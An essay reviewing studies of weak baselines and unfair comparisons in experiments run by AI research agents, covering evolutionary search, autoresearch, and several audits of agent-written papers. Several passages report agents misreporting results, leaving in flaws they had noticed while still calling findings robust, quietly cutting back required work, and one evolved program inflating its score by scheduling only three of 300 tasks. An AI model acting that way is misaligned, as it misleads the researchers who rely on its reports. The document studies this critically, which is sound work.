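A comparison of search systems can also hide a difference in their prompts. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square contains expert hints, including the best known result and advice on where to put large and small circles. The system reached its published bound in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. A rival system run without the hints would have been an unfairly weak baseline, and the effect of the prompt would have looked like a difference between search algorithms.

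Gideoni and colleagues reformulated one mathematical problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions. Every method then improved the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482. Searches by AlphaEvolve and the others under the old formulation had lowered it only from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

#### A majority vote

In the fourth task, the systems had to design scaffolds, programs that make a series of calls to a language model, to answer questions from a mathematics competition. Random sampling, a simple baseline, could evaluate 50 scaffolds. ShinkaEvolve evaluated about 60, and another system, ADAS, could run up to 90 evaluations. ShinkaEvolve and random sampling performed about equally well.

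On the test questions, majority voting (asking the model the same question five or ten times and taking the most common answer) beat the scaffolds from all three search methods. A researcher who compared only the search methods would have missed that none of their scaffolds was worth using.

Noise explains much of this, because the searches scored each scaffold on few questions and then picked the highest score, which tended to favor lucky scaffolds. The chosen scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10% between the validation and test questions, compared with about 5% for the majority vote. When Gideoni and colleagues evaluated the leading candidates more thoroughly before choosing, random sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

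#### Paying both sides in tokens

Independent sampling can get less compute than evolutionary search even when both produce the same number of programs. An evolutionary system shows the model its current program and some earlier ones, so each attempt uses more tokens. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on five tasks with three evolutionary systems, all using GPT-5 mini. Each attempt used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens with evolution and 4,000 to 6,000 with independent sampling. With equal token budgets, independent sampling would therefore get almost six attempts, on average, for each evolutionary one.

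They logged 40 runs of 200 iterations for each combination of system and task, and drew 8,000 independent programs per task. At equal token cost, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 combinations and lost on one. It led by 23–28% on the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points to be placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

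Counting tokens made less difference than the paper's title suggests. Evolution's average lead was 8.5% at equal numbers of programs and 6.9% at equal tokens, so the fairer budget removed only about a fifth of it. Checking the winning programs led to a larger correction. On a task to schedule 300 transactions, one evolved program had scored five times as high as random sampling by scheduling only three of them. When the researchers required all 300, the lead shrank to 2%.

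The result also depends on the model. On three of the tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution beat random sampling by an average of 30% with the same number of tokens, and by 53–59% on a task about planning data transfers. The comparison stopped when the pool of independent random samples ran out, while evolution was still improving, so longer runs might favour evolution further. Some of these systems therefore do outperform random sampling, which is a baseline they need to beat.

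The budget can also determine which evolutionary system performs best. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, found a task on which the method that looked worst with one run was the best with forty.

Even with larger budgets, the complex systems don't necessarily outperform simple baselines. Gideoni and colleagues cite later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment on open mathematical theorems and found a very simple pipeline to be competitive with AlphaEvolve.

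### Classical optimisation as a rival to autoresearch

Autoresearch is a program by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly edits the training script of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and checks the result. Many of the agent's changes are to hyperparameters, so a hyperparameter optimiser is the obvious baseline.

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, ran that comparison. They extracted 14 hyperparameters from the script automatically and set a range for each by hand. Every method got 24 hours of training on one GPU, repeated with three seeds. TPE, one of the classical optimisers, keeps track of which values are common in good trials and rare in bad ones and proposes more like them. CMA-ES, another, draws settings from a normal distribution and moves it towards the draws that did well. The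 score measures how well the trained model predicts text, and lower is better:

| Method | Best score, average of three seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original script | about 0.991 | – |
| Agent choosing the 14 settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| Agent editing the code, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Agent editing the code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
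| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| CMA-ES with suggestions from Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even the strongest code-editing agent falls short of TPE. The gap is only 0.0002, with a standard error of about 0.0019 (calculated from the two standard deviations, with three seeds each), so it is fairer to call the result a tie. A tie still weakens any claim that the agent is doing research, because TPE achieved the same improvement using no knowledge of language models. The comparison also favours the agents by leaving out the time that language models took to produce their suggestions.

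The agent that could only choose values for the 14 settings did worse than random search. It tried very similar configurations from early on, so it explored little. Combining CMA-ES with Opus gave the best average, which suggests that Opus adds useful information that CMA-ES lacks. However, three seeds on one task are too few to show how general this is.

The outcome of these comparisons depends heavily on how many trials each method gets. These runs allowed roughly 300 or more trials each. *AgentHPOBench* also compares agents with random search and TPE, but gives every method only five trials. An agent can draw on its training from the first trial, while TPE has to learn from results and has hardly any after five. A win for the agent under those rules would support a claim only about small budgets.

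#### Evidence for the agents

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. Two agents spent 27 days designing models to detect collisions in dashcam videos. After 50 experiments, their best score was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search.

The comparison is uneven, however. The agents' 50 experiments were the first after a final round of bug fixes. The campaign had completed more than 7,000 others by then, and the agents could see earlier results on a leaderboard, while random search started from nothing. TPE didn't get a proper trial because it could only choose among configurations that the agents had already produced. Li also appears to have developed the system under test, a common conflict of interest in such comparisons.

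Zhong and colleagues provide stronger evidence. On six of their scientific benchmarks, they ran Claude Opus again with the same hardware and the same 12 hours, but let it use only random search and TPE on the existing settings. It couldn't change the loss function or the network. The table shows the improvement over the published model, averaged over four runs for the unrestricted agent:

| Task | Unrestricted agent | Tuning only |
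|---|---|---|
| Classifying astronomical events | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Predicting DNA activity | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Cleaning up dark-matter signals | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Predicting properties of chemical mixtures | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Analysing images of Mars | 45.9% | 4.3% |
| Predicting power flow in a grid | 47.9% | 4.6% |

Tuning accounts for a little under half of the gain on the DNA and dark-matter tasks, and for about a tenth on the last three. On the power-grid task, the agent found its most useful change to the loss function in only two of the four runs, but even the other two improved the model by about 30%. So ordinary tuning can't explain the large gain on that task.

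This result probably differs from the autoresearch result because the scientific models had weaknesses that changing their settings could not fix. Karpathy's script was already a good starting point, and five minutes of training leaves limited room for new designs.

Tuning alone may still be too weak a baseline to support a claim about scientific insight. Much of the gain on the Mars images came from replacing RetinaNet with Faster R-CNN, an older object detector that is also standard. A specialist could list five or six standard detectors in a minute, and a plain search could train and tune each of them. That search takes little compute compared with 12 hours on eight GPUs, so it meets both conditions for an obvious baseline, but the experiment doesn't include it.

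## How often agents' comparisons are weak, and how human papers compare

Researchers picked many of the runs described so far because the fault was clear, so we can't use these cases to estimate how common weak baselines are. That requires an audit of many runs that weren't chosen for their faults. The best available is AutoResearchEval, whose 800 runs include several of these cases.

### The audit of 800 runs

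Fei and colleagues started with 5,878 papers from nine scientific fields. They dropped those that needed laboratory work or private data, and turned 100 of the rest into tasks covering seven fields. Each task describes what researchers in the field believed and what remained unexplained, but omits the paper's findings. On 30 tasks, the agent has a target, such as a published score to beat. The other 70 are open-ended, and the environment gives the agent no feedback on whether it is getting closer to an answer.

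Each of eight model-harness pairs attempted every task once. Six models ran in Claude Code, gpt-5-mini in Codex, and gemini-3.5-flash in Gemini CLI. The average run took 92 steps.

Experts read complete runs and sorted the faults they found into 45 patterns. A judge agent based on claude-opus-5 then examined all 800 runs, including the code, logs and data files, and a second pass matched the faults it found to the patterns. A pattern counts as established if the judge stated the fault as fact, and as partial if the judge qualified it. The judge established 12,712 faults, or about 16 per run.

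The relevant pattern, "Baseline & Ablation Deficit", covers leaving out strong baselines and failing to run proper ablations. The judge established it in 374 runs (46.8%) and found it partly present in another 163 (20.4%). It ranks 15th of the 45 patterns, behind overclaiming, which the judge established in 625 runs.

| Model | Runs with the pattern established, of 100 |
|---|---|
| glm-5.2 | 36 |
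| minimax-m3 | 36 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 46 |
| qwen3.7-max | 46 |
| opus-4.8 | 47 |
| gpt-5-mini | 48 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 51 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 64 |

Each rate comes from 100 runs and has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A chi-squared test of all eight models gives 22.1 with 7 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.002), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the spread. Without gemini-3.5-flash, the statistic drops to 8.5 with 6 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.2), so the other seven models could easily share one underlying rate. The test is approximate because it doesn't account for all the models doing the same tasks. The higher rate for gemini-3.5-flash could come from the model or from its harness, which no other model used.

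Opus-4.8 had the fewest faults in total (1,396) and qwen3.7-max had the most (1,818), but their rates of baseline and ablation faults were nearly the same, at 47% and 46%.

### What the 46.8% counts

The pattern includes missing ablations as well as weak baselines, so the figure is not a rate of weak baselines alone. An agent could beat a strong, well-tuned baseline and still get this label for not testing which part of its method helped. Fei and colleagues don't report how many of the 374 runs are of each kind.

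They also seem to apply the label more broadly than its definition allows. One of their main examples is a run on six problems that involve recovering physical parameters from observed data. By its fourth attempt the agent was beating the reference on four of the six, but a score of −12.1 on one of the others, a problem about flow through porous material, pulled the average far down. The agent identified this as the main problem, made one unsuccessful attempt to fix it, and spent the rest of its budget raising a score that was already above the reference. That was a poor use of effort, but it involved neither a weak baseline nor a missing ablation.

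The count could also miss weak baselines, because the judge gives each fault only one label and a weak baseline often comes with another fault. Fei and colleagues use the run with the oversized wavelet network as an example of overclaiming, and the run that gave its own controller a higher peak gain as an example of narrow searching. Both runs could still be among the 374, since a run can have several labels, but they may not be.

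### How far to trust the judge

To validate the judge, Fei and colleagues compared it with human experts on 50 runs. The judge and the experts agreed on individual patterns with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. After five rounds of practice and revision, the experts agreed with one another with a kappa of 0.85. A simpler judge that read only the transcript, in a single call, reached 0.53, which suggests that access to the files helped.

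These figures pool all 45 patterns. Fei and colleagues don't report agreement separately for the baselines and ablations pattern, and they have less confidence in the whole group it belongs to, because that group requires judgments about an agent's reasoning. It is easier to agree that a file contradicts a report than that a baseline should have been stronger.

If precision is the share of the judge's findings that experts would confirm, and recall is the share of the experts' findings that the judge catches, then

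corrected count = judge's count × precision / recall

The judge's pooled precision is 85.4% and its pooled recall is 80.7%. If those values applied to this pattern, the corrected count would be 396 runs, or about 49%. That is close to the uncorrected count because the judge's false alarms and misses would nearly cancel. If precision on this pattern were only 60%, with the same recall, the corrected count would be 278 runs, or 35%.

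The same validation figures give some reason to suspect that the judge overcounts faults. The judge and the experts disagreed on 7.9% of all decisions about whether a run showed a pattern. Let π be the share of decisions in which the experts found a fault. The judge missed a fault in 0.193π of decisions and wrongly added one in about 0.138π. These sum to 0.079, so π is about 0.24, or roughly 11 faults per run. In the full set, the judge found about 16 per run. The judge may have over-reported faults there, but the 50 runs may also have been better than average, or the two counts may treat partial cases differently.

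The judge was also pushed to over-report. Its instructions asked for 25 to 40 distinct issues per run, and an automatic check normally rejected an analysis with fewer than 28 issues, or with fewer than three in the section on interpreting results, where baseline faults belong. After a rejection, the next attempt had to list at least five more issues than the last. Almost any experiment has another component that could be removed, so a judge that was one issue short could easily report a missing ablation.

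Several rules discouraged padding the lists of issues. Each issue needed evidence such as a line number or an exact value, the judge was not supposed to split one problem into several, and the labelling pass could leave an issue without a pattern. Runs with a single fatal fault could also have shorter lists. Even so, the 46.8% supports the claim that these faults are common much better than the claim that they affect nearly half of all runs.

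Each agent attempted each task only once, under fixed limits on time and tokens. Fei and colleagues can't rule out that these limits caused some of the faults. None of the eight models is among the strongest released since mid-2026.

### Agents' work against scientists' own standards

Two other studies involve scientists who know the particular research question, although neither set out to measure weak baselines.

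The first study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions of two human papers that were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the questions, and they reviewed the agents' work and rejected it. The study calls this a shadow evaluation. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional GPU credits and full web access.

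Both reviewers recommended rejection. They gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 4 for quality, criticised the choice of data and experiments, and said that conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The summary of their comments doesn't list a weak baseline. The closest complaint is that the work was "not well justified over prior and comparable work", which is more about its contribution than about how it treated competing methods.

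Both agents rejected their hypotheses after tests on small datasets that were synthetic or selected by hand, and presented the negative results as findings. A weak baseline exaggerates improvements, so it would have helped these papers little, since they claimed none. The equivalent fault in a paper with a negative result is testing the new idea too weakly to give it a fair chance, and the reviewers found this.

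R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents spent $1,130 and $1,235, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the poor experiments. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness had similar problems. But two papers are too few to establish a rate, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach.

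In a second, larger study, *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US Department of Energy laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and to state what each must achieve to succeed. The 15 resulting tasks cover fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Agents received the original paper with its code and data, had no time limit, and submitted a paper, code and logs.

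The main results cover nine agents and 135 submissions. Some passages still give 105 submissions, which matches the seven agents named in the set-up description. That list omits Claude-Opus-5.5 and GPT-6-Astra, so the lower number probably comes from an earlier version.

None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions the scientists set, and 114 failed the conditions on integrity. GPT-6-Astra, not the scientists, graded the submissions, judging each one four times. It was also one of the nine agents tested, and it got the best scores.

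Two of the integrity categories concern comparisons. The table shows them next to the two most common categories, with the agents in groups that have 45 submissions each:

| Fault | Claude-Opus-4.8, Claude-Opus-5, Claude-Fable-5 | Claude-Opus-5.5, GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT-6-Astra | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K3, GLM-5.3 | All 135 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported baseline results | 3 | 0 | 12 | 15 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 9 | 0 | 12 | 21 |
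| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 39 | 8 | 38 | 85 |
| Paper and code don't match | 42 | 10 | 38 | 90 |

Misreported baselines were therefore fairly rare, at 11%, and absent from the work of the three strongest agents. But a baseline can be weak without being misreported, as when an agent trains it badly and reports its poor score accurately.

The scientists' requirements for reproducing a baseline bear more directly on weak baselines. GPT-6-Astra failed these requirements in 5 of its 15 submissions, and the three open-weight models (whose trained weights are public) failed them in 31 of 45. The agents had the original code, so setting up the baseline should have been easier than in AutoResearchEval. A failure doesn't necessarily mean that the baseline scored too low, because the agent may have skipped it or reproduced only part of it.

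Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 runs and found 21 in which the agent had cut back the required work without permission. These cutbacks include switching to an easier comparison, running fewer experiments and narrowing the aim, and they don't report how many of the 21 runs involved an easier comparison.

A submission could fail the scientists' standard and still treat its baseline fairly. In one run, GPT-5.6-Sol found that its method beat the baseline when it trained on 80% of the data but lost when it used all of it, and also lost on three further materials. The agent wrote the paper around these results instead of improving the method, so it missed the scientist's targets, but it didn't weaken the baseline to hide the losses. The failure of all 135 submissions therefore doesn't show that all of their comparisons were weak.

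### The study that rated agents above humans

The main contrary evidence comes from Ahmad and colleagues' preprint *A Society of AI Scientists* (2026). According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), 936 agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing 936 studies and shared them on a common server with their code and data. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. People supplied topics, hardware and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers.

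Ahmad and colleagues matched 202 of these studies with human preprints from the same months, and two Gemini models rated the full texts without author information. According to the Russian-language article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), the agents' papers averaged 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, compared with 7.00 for the human papers. The agents' papers also scored higher on whether their claims matched the evidence presented (9.32 to 7.23). The human papers scored slightly higher on novelty and significance.

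The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones overall. This is one reason to doubt that agents' experiments are so much more rigorous that their baselines should be better too.

A bigger reason is that the raters saw only text. They could check whether a paper named a baseline, described how the researchers tuned it, and reported several seeds and error bars, all of which agents can easily produce. But without the code, they couldn't tell whether it did what the paper described, or whether it treated the baseline differently in a way the paper left out. In the building-energy run, for example, the evidence against the comparison was a list of inputs in the code.

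Ahmad and colleagues' own data suggest that this matters. One of the laboratories founded a journal with agents as referees. To test referees that read only the text, the laboratory gave them 16 flawed drafts and the corrected versions. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected versions. They couldn't distinguish a hidden weakness from one that the corrected versions disclosed.

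In another test, a guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The referees could therefore only partly tell from reading the text which problems were serious.

All 21 text-only judge set-ups that Ahmad and colleagues tested also failed a basic check with scrambled text. Times Higher Education quotes them as saying that agents "overlooked errors in experimental code" when evaluation relied on text alone.

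The rating of 9.32 out of 10 for matching claims to evidence also looks far too generous given other results from the study. The agents' journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed. Human researchers make this mistake too, so the agents may still be better by comparison.

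One comparison in the study does mention baselines. In continual learning, where a model must learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, Maier reports that 76% of 166 human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 11% of 125 agent studies. The human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favour new methods that beat existing ones, while the agents mostly diagnosed problems in tests they had built themselves. Neither percentage measures how well the baselines were run. The low agent figure does suggest that weak baselines were less likely to mislead readers in the agents' work, because few of the studies claimed to beat a baseline.

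### A rate for human papers

The clearest figure for human papers comes from McGreivy and Hakim's 2024 review, *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. They found 76 articles that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and claimed to outperform a standard numerical method. Of these, 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline for the comparison.

McGreivy and Hakim's two rules for a fair comparison were that it should match the two methods on accuracy or running time, and that the standard method should be efficient for the problem.

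The first rule matters because numerical solvers can trade accuracy for speed. Doubling the resolution of a two-dimensional simulation in each direction gives four times as many grid points, and many solvers must also halve the time step, so the work increases eightfold. If researchers run such a solver at four times the resolution it needs to match the learned solver's accuracy, it takes 64 times as long as necessary. The learned solver can then look dozens of times faster even if it is no faster at equal accuracy.

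This 79% and the 46.8% for agents measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show whether agents or people are more careful.

The biggest difference is the denominator. McGreivy and Hakim counted only articles that claimed a win, whereas Fei and colleagues counted every run, including those that claimed no win or made no comparison between methods. Weak baselines make wins more likely, so they are more common among wins than among comparisons in general. Suppose 40 of 100 comparisons have a weak baseline, and the new method wins 36 of those and 15 of the 60 fair comparisons. Weak baselines then make up 40% of all comparisons but 71% of the wins (36 of 51), even though both figures describe the same researchers with the same habits.

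Publication can widen the gap further. If journals prefer papers in which the new method wins, they will also tend to select papers with weak baselines. The 800 agent runs did not go through this selection.

The definitions differ too. If 60% of the 374 agent runs had a baseline fault and the rest lacked only an ablation, 28% of all 800 runs would have a baseline fault. If also only 400 of the 800 runs needed a baseline, the rate among those would be 56%. Both assumptions are hypothetical, but Fei and colleagues' published totals are consistent with both.

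The reviewers also had different evidence. McGreivy and Hakim judged published research using two rules suited to one field. Fei and colleagues' judge covered seven fields, with access to each agent's complete files and a quota of faults to find. If a human paper's code was never released, a reviewer might not notice that one line of it had left a baseline without an important input.

Even among human papers, the rate depends heavily on the field and the test. Simple methods could beat nearly all the reproducible neural recommenders, but they matched or beat only a third of the published scores that Ellington and colleagues tested. These studies measure whether a simpler method can match or beat the published one, which is different from whether the original paper's baseline was weak. The researchers may also have chosen fields where they already suspected a problem.

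Whether agents run weak baselines more often than people do is still an open question. Ahmad and colleagues matched agents' papers with human ones, but their raters read only the text. Fei and colleagues inspected the code, but only for agents' papers. A fair comparison would take papers by agents and by humans in the same field that all claim to beat a baseline, and have the same reviewers inspect the code without knowing who wrote it.

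## Why research agents run weak comparisons

Agents may run weak comparisons for four plausible reasons. An agent may be trying to raise its own method's score, copying the habits of published papers, or running out of time and compute before giving the baseline proper attention. It may also notice the fault and leave it in. Fei and colleagues measured how often agents leave in serious flaws they have found, but not how often the flaw was a weak baseline. The other three explanations are conjectures with indirect evidence, and several could apply to the same run.

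### Only the new method's score counts

Many agents have instructions to beat a published result, and they keep any edit that raises their score. Work on the baseline can't raise that score, and can lower it if the score is the margin over a baseline that the agent runs itself.

Jr. AI Scientist works this way, but its design shows only that the pressure exists. Researchers could measure the pressure's effect by giving some agents credit for strengthening the baseline and checking whether their comparisons improve.

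This is probably not the main cause, because the faults do not consistently favour the agent's own method. The agents that built the grasping network and rebuilt tauFisher broke the methods they were testing and reported that the methods had failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, both agents rejected their own hypotheses after weak tests. AutoResearchEval's 70 open-ended tasks also gave agents no score to improve during the run. A preference for any clear finding, positive or negative, would fit these cases better than a preference for wins. Models might learn such a preference in training if definite answers earn more reward than inconclusive ones, but this is speculation.

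### Habits learned from papers

Language models learn partly from research papers, and in some fields most papers that claim an improvement compare against weak baselines. Papers also leave out much of the work behind a strong baseline. One that took a week to tune may appear only as a row in the results table. A model could therefore learn how to report a comparison without learning how to make it fair.

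Trehan and Chopra found that models fall back on defaults from their training data, so agents can pick up habits of this kind, but their examples were libraries and commands rather than neglected baselines. If agents copy this neglect from papers, it should be most common in the fields where human researchers neglect baselines most. Other researchers could test this with the runs and annotations that Fei and colleagues released from seven fields, but they would also need to know how often human papers in those fields neglect baselines.

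Agents often know what a good comparison requires, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. The agent in the heating-and-cooling run knew what R-squared to expect and asked for a persistence forecast in its own review. Training data presumably includes many papers without strong baselines, along with textbooks that teach their use and reviews in which the reviewer insists on them. An agent might imitate an author when it writes the paper and a reviewer when it writes the review, and so leave out a strong baseline and then criticize the omission.

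### Time and compute

An agent with a fixed budget may get the baseline running, move on to the new method and never return to the baseline. In AutoResearchEval, each run had four hours, plus an hour to set up the environment. The printed prompt includes an instruction to save a preliminary answer to a file as soon as the agent has a first result, because automatic scoring uses only that file. An agent at risk of running out of time could reasonably settle for the first comparison that works.

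Fei and colleagues don't report how fault rates varied with the remaining budget, so the size of this effect is unknown. If running short of budget is an important cause, weak baselines should be more common in runs that came close to the limit and less common when the limit is longer. Agents should also be more likely to neglect baselines that use more of the budget.

That last prediction fits the known cases poorly. A persistence forecast takes almost no compute, and the LSTM in the building-energy run needed only another input. Some agents also stop long before the limit. One agent running qwen3.7-max wrote a hypothesis, said it was ready for its next instruction and ended the run after about 65 seconds. The judge found premature stopping in 44 of gpt-5-mini's 100 runs and 7 of opus-4.8's, yet the two models had almost the same rate of baseline and ablation faults.

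The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave up their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours. They finished with hours left and most of their money unspent, although their papers didn't meet their own standard. A larger budget alone might therefore not have helped.

### Flaws that agents find and leave in

The most common fault in AutoResearchEval is what Fei and colleagues call uncorrected self-awareness. The agent identifies a severe flaw while reviewing its work but delivers the conclusion without fixing it. The judge found this in 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%). In 502 runs, including some of the same ones, the agent's final check missed a critical flaw.

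In one example, an agent running opus-4.8 calculated an energy difference of about 2.0 kcal/mol between two mirror-image forms of a molecule, enough to imply a 93% excess of one form. The control, an otherwise identical model, gave exactly 0.0. The agent explained in its review that the control had to give zero because it used the same 231 molecular arrangements for both forms. The comparison was therefore partly circular. The agent also noted that single energies varied by about 9 kcal/mol and that one random seed reversed the sign of the result. In its conclusion, it still called the difference "robust" and compared it with the control's zero. The task's automatic scoring gave the run full marks.

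The measured 82.5% is a share of runs (660 of 800), so an agent that found ten serious flaws and fixed nine could still be included. It also covers flaws of every kind. The judge established a baseline or ablation fault in 374 runs, so at least 374 + 660 − 800 = 234 runs are in both groups. Even in those 234, the flaw that the agent noticed may have been something other than the baseline or ablation fault.

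The instructions may have raised the rate too. The printed prompt tells the agent to reread its report as a sceptical reviewer, add a review that names the single weakest point, and say what evidence would change the verdict. It doesn't tell the agent to fix that weakness, although the answer template does ask for honest hedging when the evidence is weak. An agent could follow the review instructions exactly by naming a serious flaw and leaving it in, which the judge was told to count as a fault.

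The same behaviour appeared in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, where the agents got AI reviews of their drafts over dozens of rounds and their self-review never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats to their existing findings, and they kept pursuing unpromising directions.

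Ineffective review explains why a weak baseline goes uncorrected, but not why the agent ran it. It should matter most for faults that are easy to see, such as an LSTM that barely beats a constant prediction. It can't explain why an agent never thought of a simple baseline.

### The model or the harness

Fei and colleagues trace these faults to the models. They argue that current models lack a "metacognitive loop" in which they reliably check their results, act on the problems they find and question whether their method was sound. Their main evidence is that the same patterns recur in all eight model-harness pairs. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether orchestration, the software that directs an agent's steps, could make up for this.

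The design of their study can't separate the two explanations, because no model ran in more than one harness:

| Harness | Model | Runs with a known flaw left in, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | claude-sonnet-5 | 82 |
| Claude Code | opus-4.8 | 84 |
| Claude Code | glm-5.2 | 84 |
| Claude Code | minimax-m3 | 84 |
| Claude Code | deepseek-v4-pro | 87 |
| Claude Code | qwen3.7-max | 92 |
| Codex | gpt-5-mini | 87 |
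| Gemini CLI | gemini-3.5-flash | 60 |

The differences among the six models in Claude Code are small enough to be chance (chi-squared of 5.1 with 5 degrees of freedom, p ≈ 0.4). The similarity could come from a weakness that all current models share, but it could also come from the harness or from instructions common to all the runs. The only clear exception, gemini-3.5-flash, ran in a different harness, so its lower rate could be due to the model or the harness. The lower rate also doesn't necessarily mean better work. The judge found superficial self-review in 54 of its runs, compared with 18 of opus-4.8's, so gemini-3.5-flash may have knowingly left in fewer flaws because it found fewer.

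Fei and colleagues give the harness a larger role in their explanation than in their headline. They point out that nothing in the system requires the report to change after a review, and that a system could refuse a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. They think this wouldn't work for ideas the agent never considered, since there would be nothing in the record to check. For familiar kinds of task, though, a harness could supply some of the missing ideas, for instance by running a persistence forecast in every forecasting experiment.

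Cong Lu, who co-created the AI Scientist, argued in *Nature*'s news report "AI isn't ready to research itself" (13 August 2026; Chinese translation in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究*, 2026) that the agents in the shadow evaluations had too few guardrails. He thought a more constraining harness, like the AI Scientist's, would easily solve some of the problems. Sayash Kapoor, one of the study's leaders, replied that his team had tried to give the AI a fair chance and had even extended the deadline. The team is still improving its scaffold, the guidance and progress checks around the agent.

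Both men have a stake in the answer, as Lu helped build a competing system and Kapoor calls himself an AI sceptic. Lu also claimed only that a stricter harness would solve some of the problems. Even the AI Scientist-v2, which makes the agent tune a baseline first, could accept a baseline that scores far below published results.

The shadow-evaluation team repeated its evaluation with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that the first harness, a modified version of OpenClaw, was the only cause. But the model and the harness changed together, and the repeat didn't test the kind of strict harness that Lu has in mind. The original agents had also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be. More instructions might therefore do little, but a harness that enforced the rules could still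 help.

The harness an agent runs in can affect the quality of its analysis. Scripps AI Enablement's *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated* describes BiomniBench-DA, which grades agents' complete runs on 100 biological data-analysis tasks for qualities such as method selection and statistical rigour. Nine models scored within about five points of one another in the same harness, Terminus-2, and Opus scored higher in Claude Code than in Terminus-2. These scores don't separately measure how agents handle baselines.

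### An experiment to separate the two views

A better experiment would run several models in the same set of harnesses, on the same tasks and with equal budgets. It would need at least three versions of the review stage:

1. The agent reviews its report and may submit it unchanged.
2. The agent has instructions to fix any serious flaw it names before submitting.
3. The harness withholds the report until a separate checker confirms that the agent has fixed the flaw or withdrawn the claim that depends on it.

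Evaluators who didn't know which version had produced a report would then carefully rerun its baselines and record how much of each claimed gain remained. If the harness is mainly responsible, enforced revision should make weak baselines much rarer for every model. If the model is mainly responsible, the rate of weak baselines should change little across harnesses and differ more between models. Better baselines under the second version would suggest that the original instructions were at fault.

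The experiment would need about 130 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the fault rate from 47% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level. The evaluators should also count how many reports still contain a useful comparison, because an agent could satisfy the checker by deleting every claim that depends on the baseline. The shadow-evaluation agents did something similar when they kept adding caveats. According to *Nature*'s report, as translated by Huxiu, their claims shrank until they meant nothing.

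### Which human explanations apply to agents

Researchers had explanations for weak comparisons before agents ran any. In *Winner's Curse?*, Sculley, Snoek and colleagues (2018) argued that machine learning had advanced quickly without a matching increase in rigour. They blamed incentives that reward "wins", where a new method beats earlier ones on a benchmark. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticised papers that combine several changes without establishing which one produced the gain. They speculated that strong results excuse weak arguments, that the field had outgrown its supply of experienced reviewers, and that researchers' incentives were misaligned.

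An agent has no career to advance, so publication incentives affect it only through its instructions, its training and the people who run it. Those people still gain from wins. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* points out that generating papers costs little, so a developer can submit many and disclose only the acceptances. Like journals' preference for wins, this selection can favour weak baselines even if the agent has no preference.

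The effort of running baselines explains weak comparisons much less for agents than for people. A person can spend days getting someone else's code to work, whereas an agent can do another run with hardly any human labour, though it takes compute and time. Training a large competing model can still be too expensive, but leaving out a linear model is harder to excuse in an agent's work than in a person's.

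Rendle and colleagues suspected that the researchers who wrote the film-rating papers were unfamiliar with the competing methods, and this explanation partly applies to agents. An agent has probably read about far more methods than any one researcher, but it may lack practical experience with them, and it can't build that experience if it starts each project afresh. The agent that fed Dreamer rewards of zero, for example, had presumably read about how Dreamer works. But an agent should be less partial to its own method than a human inventor is, because it hasn't spent months working on it.

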